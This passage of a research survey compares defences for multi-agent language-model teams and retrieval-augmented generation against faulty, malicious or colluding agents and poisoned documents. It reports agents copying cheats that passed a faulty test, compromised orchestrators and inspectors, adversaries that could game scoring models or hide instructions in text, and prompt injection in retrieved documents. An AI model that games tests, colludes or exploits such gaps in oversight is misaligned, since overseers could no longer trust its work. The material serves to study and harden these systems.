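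Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and nothing marked any work as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, 30% of the other 191 agents were cheating three rounds after the first ones copied the cheat. Those 57 or so agents, plus the planted cheater, raised f from one to about 58. A guarantee that tolerates only one bad agent would no longer hold, but a guarantee that tolerates 85, the classical maximum for 256 participants without signatures, still would.

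Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12%. In small teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in the team's chat if the record showed that the check had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the record didn't show whether it had.

Agents in the experiment had an unusually strong reason to copy cheats, since honest work could never pass the faulty test. Cheating spread through the networks on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second. Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so one experiment isn't enough to rank the companies' models.

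### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the differences come from how a team forms its final answer. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to five specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B and combined the six in several ways. The table gives the largest fall in average performance across ten tests.

| How the six models work together | Largest fall |
|---|---|
| A trained graph network picks one model for each question | 35.0% |
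| A language model picks one model for each question | 21.7% |
| Models revise their answers using one another's feedback | 7.1% |
| Models debate | 4.8% |
| Software averages the models' scores for each possible next word | None |

If the system picks one model for each question, the other models can't outvote the malicious model when it is picked. Averaging did best here, even though an average has a breakdown point of zero, because the malicious model's scores were of ordinary size.

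Team structure also affects how much harm a faulty agent does. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into teams running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% when agents passed work along a chain, 10.5% when they talked as equals, and 5.5% when a higher-level agent compared the work of several others. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because one of the two chain systems and one of the two systems of equals were tested only on writing code, the most vulnerable task.

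Across all the teams, a faulty agent cut performance by 22.6% on code, 9.9% on maths and 4.7% on translation. One wrong line can stop a program from working, while one poor phrase only slightly lowers a translation's score. Some errors helped, because an obvious planted bug could make another agent ask for corrections, and the team then fixed older bugs as well.

The adversary's skill also varies between experiments. In systems that pick one model, Yang and colleagues found that a model instructed to misbehave reduced performance by 3.2% on average, while one trained to misbehave reduced it by 12.3%. The colluders in *MADBench* were ordinary models with malicious instructions, so GPT-6 Astra's good result doesn't show how it would do against an adversary trained to persuade it.

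A more capable model may be better at recognising false claims, which would explain why GPT-4o resisted persuasion better than GPT-3.5, and GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-4o. But an agent can copy a cheat without believing anything false. The gpt-5.6-luna agents copied cheats despite an explicit rule against cheating. Accuracy under debate is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow the rules when its teammates break them.

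### The orchestrator as a single point of failure

When Liu and colleagues gave the orchestrator malicious instructions, every attack on accuracy and every attempt to cause an unauthorised action succeeded. The accuracy result is unsurprising, since the instructions told the orchestrator to ignore the other agents and return a wrong answer. The five other agents were all honest, so limiting the number of bad agents among them would not have helped. The orchestrator also writes every agent's instructions, so it can mislead all of them before any discussion starts.

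Faults in agents that direct others also seem to do more damage than faults in agents that carry out the work. Huang and colleagues found that one coding team's accuracy was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. Another team's accuracy was 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the agent following them was. Each difference could be due to chance, since there were only 164 test problems, but both are in the same direction.

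An adversary may be able to mislead the orchestrator without taking it over, because the orchestrator, unlike software that only counts votes, reads text that others have written. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an agent noticed a bug in a program but approved the same code when a comment said the bug had been fixed.

A supervisor can limit the damage from ordinary members. Yang and colleagues had an outside model score each member's first answer and exclude the lowest scorers before the members collaborated. Their defences restored 95% of the original performance on average, although the debating teams had kept about that much without any defence. The benefit was clearer where the damage was severe. In a system that picks one model to answer each question, a malicious model cut the score on one safety test from 61% to 17%, and adding the supervisor raised it to 48%.

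Huang and colleagues tried an inspector that checks and corrects every message. In a coding team with a faulty programmer, this raised accuracy from 43% to 74%, close to the 76% the team reached without a fault. Neither study tested what happens when the supervisor or inspector is compromised. An adversary who controlled the inspector could rewrite every message in the team, even if all the other agents were honest.

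## Aggregation rules designed for teams of AI agents

A majority vote uses only the agents' final answers, so it fails whenever most agents give the same wrong one. Researchers have proposed rules that use more information, such as an agent's confidence, another model's assessment of its answer, or its past record. Some of these rules appear to work even when most agents are bad. They can do so only if the extra information separates right answers from wrong ones, and an adversary may be able to falsify that information.

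### Weighting answers by confidence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, propose a rule called CP-WBFT, in which every answer comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. It has two steps:

1. Each agent looks at its neighbours' answers and adopts one that has a higher confidence than its own.
2. The team chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

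Because step 2 uses an average, one agent with a confidence of 0.95 beats six with 0.90.

The simplest way to get an agent's confidence in its answer is to ask for it. Zheng and colleagues also tried *probes*, small statistical models that estimate from an agent's internal activations whether its answer is right. They trained the probes on answers they had marked as right or wrong.

The best results came from probes in a team where every agent heard from all the others. Its one good agent and six bad ones all ended with the right answer to every question, both on arithmetic problems and on a test of whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. Zheng and colleagues point out that six bad agents out of seven is far above the classical limit of one third.

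The test was much easier than this comparison suggests. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task and picked ones that a stronger model tended to get right and a weaker one wrong. The good agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the six bad ones on Llama 3 8B. Nobody told the bad agents to lie or collude, so they were honest but often wrong. Before the agents communicated, one answer in seven was right, and the probes had to pick it out. The probes were good at this kind of task, classifying answers correctly 84 to 95% of the time on separate test questions.

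Results were weaker when agents stated their own confidence. With one GPT-4o-mini agent and six bad agents running on GPT-3.5, average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% on arithmetic, but only from 26% to 30% on the harmless questions. Since average accuracy on arithmetic started at 70%, the six bad agents must have initially been right at least 65% of the time.

These results are consistent with the one-third limit, which applies when participants can't check what they hear, messages are unsigned, and an adversary can tell each participant something different. Here the bad agents told every agent the same thing, and the probes provided a fairly reliable check. A receiver that can recognise a right answer needs only one honest source. Classical agreement is also trivial with six bad agents out of seven, because the one honest agent has no other honest agent to disagree with.

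### Letting the receiver do the scoring

A real adversary can claim a confidence of 1. In a fully connected team, every less confident agent may then adopt the adversary's answer in step 1. Probes don't necessarily prevent this, because an adversary that runs its own agent can also report a false probe reading.

Lee and colleagues therefore have each agent score the answers it receives and ignore whatever confidence the sender claims. Their rule, Self-Anchored Consensus, assumes that no reliable agent has more than F bad neighbours. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. A round then has four steps:

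1. Every agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent asks its own model to solve the problem again and score each neighbour's answer.
3. It lists the neighbours that scored lower than its own answer, and drops up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and then revises its own answer or keeps it.

Suppose F = 3, and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Four of the neighbours' answers score below 0.8. The agent drops the lowest three and reads the answers that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 before revising its own.

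Lee and colleagues compared Self-Anchored Consensus with CP-WBFT on 30 commonsense questions. Four of the seven agents ran on GPT-5 and two on the weaker GPT-4o. The seventh was an adversary that sent off-topic answers and claimed full confidence. In a fully connected team, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% under CP-WBFT, but was 69.5% both before and after six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus. These averages count the adversary as wrong every time, so they can't exceed 86%. Among the six honest agents, final accuracy was about 17% under CP-WBFT and 81% under Self-Anchored Consensus.

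If the communication network is (F + 1)-robust, every answer an agent keeps provably has a score at least as high as the lowest score that agent gives to any reliable agent's answer. To keep a bad neighbour's answer that scores below its own, the agent must have dropped F other answers with scores no higher. At most F − 1 of those can come from bad neighbours, so at least one comes from a reliable agent.

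This argument doesn't depend on which answers are true. If the agent's model scores a persuasive lie at 0.9 and the right answer at 0.6, the agent may drop the right answer and keep the lie, and the guarantee still holds. The minimum can also be very low. If one reliable answer is badly explained and scores 0.2, a lie that scores 0.3 can stay.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that reliable agents remain connected to one another after the filtering, but they prove only that some agent, possibly an adversarial one, can still reach all the others. With three adversaries among seven agents and F = 3, a reliable agent whose model ranks the lies above the truth can drop all three of its reliable neighbours.

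The scoring worked well in most of the tests, and discussion sometimes helped. On 500 maths problems, average accuracy in a fully connected team of small models rose from 55.7% to 62.1%. But an immediate vote would sometimes have done better. In one test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries on competition maths. After six rounds, a majority vote was right on 93.3% of the problems under Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% under CP-WBFT. A vote before the first round would have scored 100%, because all four honest agents started with the right answer to every problem.

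The rule also takes many model calls, one per agent at the start and two more per agent in each round, so seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls instead of seven. The adversary in these tests always replayed a weak model's answer to some other question. An adversary that wrote its answers to get high scores from the scoring models, or hid instructions to them in the text, would be a harder test.

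### Separate evaluators

In Self-Anchored Consensus, even a weak agent has to judge answers as well as give them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system that gives these two jobs to different agents. *Workers* answer the question without seeing each other's replies and send their answers to *evaluators*. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, and shares its scores with the other evaluators. The evaluators then take the geometric median of the scores for each answer and choose the answer with the highest result.

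DecentLLMs has no leader agent. In systems where a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it, several bad leaders in a row can cause long delays. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were bad, while two leader-based designs took longer with each additional bad leader.

The design assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that most agents in each group are honest. Then bad evaluators can shift an answer's score only by a limited amount. For the best answer to win, the honest evaluators must also recognise it, and its lead over the next answer must be larger than the shift bad evaluators can cause.

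In one example from their paper, Jo and Park had evaluators rank ten answers, one of them from a bad worker. They started with eight honest evaluators and added bad ones one at a time. The system chose a correct answer with up to six bad evaluators, but with seven it chose the bad worker's answer. Seven out of 15 is a minority, so the geometric median had not broken down. But if all eight honest scores are within a distance r of the correct score, seven bad ones can push the median up to 2.07r away from it, which can be enough to change the ranking.

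The honest evaluators made mistakes too. In the same example with a single bad evaluator, a wrong answer came fourth, ahead of two right ones and only about five points out of 100 below the winner. The bad worker was easy to spot because its answer contained advertisements and altered numbers. Jo and Park acknowledge that subtler lies could succeed more often when honest scores vary widely.

On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with estimates of 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based vote. Jo and Park didn't run those votes but assumed they would settle on an answer about a third or halfway down the evaluators' ranking, so the comparison mainly shows that the top-ranked answer is better than a lower-ranked one. The evaluators were also much stronger than the workers. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, while the largest worker had 27 billion parameters, so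 one evaluator answering alone might have done at least as well as the whole system.

### Learning which agents to believe

An evaluator's opinion can also affect how much weight an agent has on later questions. In Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, every agent starts with a credibility of, for example, 0.5. After each question, a judge gives the team's answer a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution c to it. An agent's credibility C then becomes

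C(1 + ηcr),

where η sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.5, an agent that contributed 60% of a completely wrong answer falls from 0.5 to 0.35. On the next question, a coordinating model sees the agents' answers together with their credibilities and writes the final answer.

This resembles weighted voting with expert advice, where the receiver's mistakes have a proven limit as long as the receiver later learns the truth. Here the feedback comes from another language model, GPT-4o mini in most of the experiments, so no such limit applies. Ebrahimi and colleagues rely on experiments instead.

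The tests used teams of five small models, three of which were instructed to introduce subtle errors. The coordinator did better with credibility scores than without them in nearly every test. For example, the scores raised one Qwen2.5 7B team's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 65% to 75.5%. However, a plain majority vote did even better on those problems, even though most of the agents were adversarial. Some adversaries had switched to the right answer during the discussion, which a determined adversary would not do.

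The quality of the judge made a large difference. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a 3-billion-parameter model, the Qwen team's accuracy on arithmetic fell by 54%. They acknowledge that if a better judge is available, it might be more effective to give it the questions directly. A credibility system makes more sense when good feedback is too expensive to get for every question, because the team can use what it learns from some questions on the rest. As with any rule based on past records, an adversary can still earn a high score on unimportant questions and then lie about an important one.

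### Writing one answer in turns

A vote can ignore a good argument from an honest minority. Suppose three of five AI travel agents have secret instructions to recommend Hotel X. It wins the vote even if the other two notice that it has too few rooms. As with the limit of one half for numbers, a better way of counting would not solve this. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves this for any rule that uses only the answers and treats all agents and all answers alike. If such a rule favours the truth when two of the five agents are lying, it has a less than even chance of finding the truth when three are.

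In the proposed solution, the agents write one answer together. They take turns adding up to 100 tokens to a shared text, and each agent reads everything written so far before it continues. This lets an honest agent add "Hotel X has too few rooms" before the group settles on a recommendation. The team writes five such texts and votes on their conclusions.

The theory gives a condition for progress. Suppose each honest turn reduces the error in the shared reasoning by at least R on average, and each corrupted turn increases it by at most D. The error then falls on average over a full cycle if the corrupted share is below

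R/(R + D).

With three corrupted agents out of five, 2R must therefore be greater than 3D. On 32 questions, an honest turn moved the text towards the right answer by an average of 0.352 on a log-odds scale (R), while a corrupted turn moved it 0.047 the other way (D). Two honest turns (0.704 in total) therefore outweighed three corrupted ones (0.141).

When most agents were corrupted, writing in turns raised accuracy by 25.1 percentage points over a majority vote across five models and six sets of reasoning questions. In one test with three of five agents corrupted, accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 0.8% for the vote. Ordinary debate, in which agents read each other's complete answers before revising, gained only 4.0 points over voting. When a minority was corrupted, writing in turns made almost no difference on average (+0.1 points), but individual results ranged from a loss of 17.1 points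 to a gain of 28.2.

These figures depend on D being small, and D was small partly because the corrupted agents weren't trying to make the wrong answer win. In the main tests, they were ordinary models whose prompt included a sentence expressing confidence in a particular wrong answer. They still read the shared reasoning, and good reasoning could change what they wrote.

An adversary that ignored the reasoning could do much more damage. The shared text ends as soon as an agent produces an end marker or adds nothing, so the adversary could write "The answer is C" on its turn and stop. Every agent contributes to all five texts, so one adversary could do this in each of them, whereas in a simple vote it would control one answer out of five. The experiments didn't include an adversary like this, and the condition for progress gives no protection against one, because D would be large.

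### Reading each document separately

A shared text lets every agent affect every answer. The opposite approach prevents sources from affecting each other, which is especially useful when the sources are documents. Many AI systems search for documents relevant to a question and put them all into one prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A single poisoned document can then control the whole reply, for example by containing an instruction to ignore the others.

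*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, which isolates the documents and then aggregates the results. In the simplest version, the model answers the question once for each document, seeing only that document, and software counts each answer as one vote. A poisoned document can make the model give any answer, but this affects only that document's vote.

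Suppose the system retrieves ten documents about the world's highest mountain, and two are poisoned. The result is safe if the leading answer among the other eight is more than two votes ahead, as in the first two rows below.

| Votes from the eight honest documents | Worst case after two false votes | Is the result safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Everest 8 | 8 to 2 | Yes |
| Everest 5, K2 2, no answer 1 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
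| Everest 5, K2 3 | 5 to 5 | No |
| Everest 2, no answer 6 | 2 to 2 | No |

This guarantee holds whatever text the poisoned documents contain, including prompt injection, and even if the adversary knows exactly how the defence works. The model doesn't need to recognise lies, but the number of poisoned documents must be limited, so the guarantee depends on the search engine to stop one adversary from filling the results with its own pages. The last row shows that if few honest documents contain the answer, two poisoned documents are enough to match them.

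Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues solve this by extracting keywords from each reply, counting each keyword at most once per reply, and asking the model to answer from the most common keywords alone. For longer texts, they have the model read each document separately, then add up the probabilities it gives each possible next word across the documents. Every probability is between 0 and 1, so one document can change each total by at most 1.

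Most tests of RobustRAG allowed for one poisoned document among ten. On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It could guarantee a right answer even under attack on 38% of the questions. On the other 33% that it got right, some attack might succeed. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

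The main drawback is that the model can't combine facts from different documents. Suppose the question is which of two film directors was born first, and each birth year appears in a different document. A model that reads either document alone has to reply "I don't know". If two poisoned documents both name the wrong director, that answer wins by two votes to none.

Xiang and colleagues let the model read documents in small groups, but this helps only a little. If ten documents in random order form five pairs, the two birth years are in the same pair one time in nine. Even then, that pair has only one vote, and the poisoned documents may have two. With two groups of five, the birth years are together more often, but two poisoned documents can corrupt both groups.

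*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to keep. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, the software picks the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads all the documents in that set together, so it can combine facts from different documents.

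In the directors example, both birth years would stay in the set, but the two lies probably would too, because "I don't know" doesn't contradict any other answer. A poisoned document that gets through also goes back into the same prompt as the honest ones, where it can control the whole reply.

The proof covers cases where at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned and the contradiction detector makes few enough errors. The probability of keeping a poisoned document then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With eight honest documents, the detector must falsely report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. The detector that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on ordinary test sentences and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. With a perfect detector, the method would work against any minority of poisoned documents.

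Reading every document separately also takes many calls to the model. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by converting each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It forms every possible group of, say, three texts and finds the group at the centre of the smallest ball containing more than half of the groups. The model answers from a weighted average of that group's embeddings. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also uses geometric consensus to choose what the model reads.

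Tan and colleagues' guarantee holds only if more than half of the groups contain no poisoned text. Ten texts form 120 groups of three. One poisoned text leaves 84 of them clean, but two leave only 56, so the condition fails even though 80% of the texts are honest. Groups of two would still meet the condition, because 28 of the 45 groups would be clean. In tests on questions from web searches, with 20% of the texts poisoned, the method answered correctly 71% of the time and the attacks succeeded 1% of the time.

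The proof limits how far poisoned texts can move the combined embedding. This does not guarantee a correct answer, because two sentences that differ only in the name of a mountain can have very similar embeddings. Tan and colleagues designed the method mainly for false information and largely set aside prompt injection.
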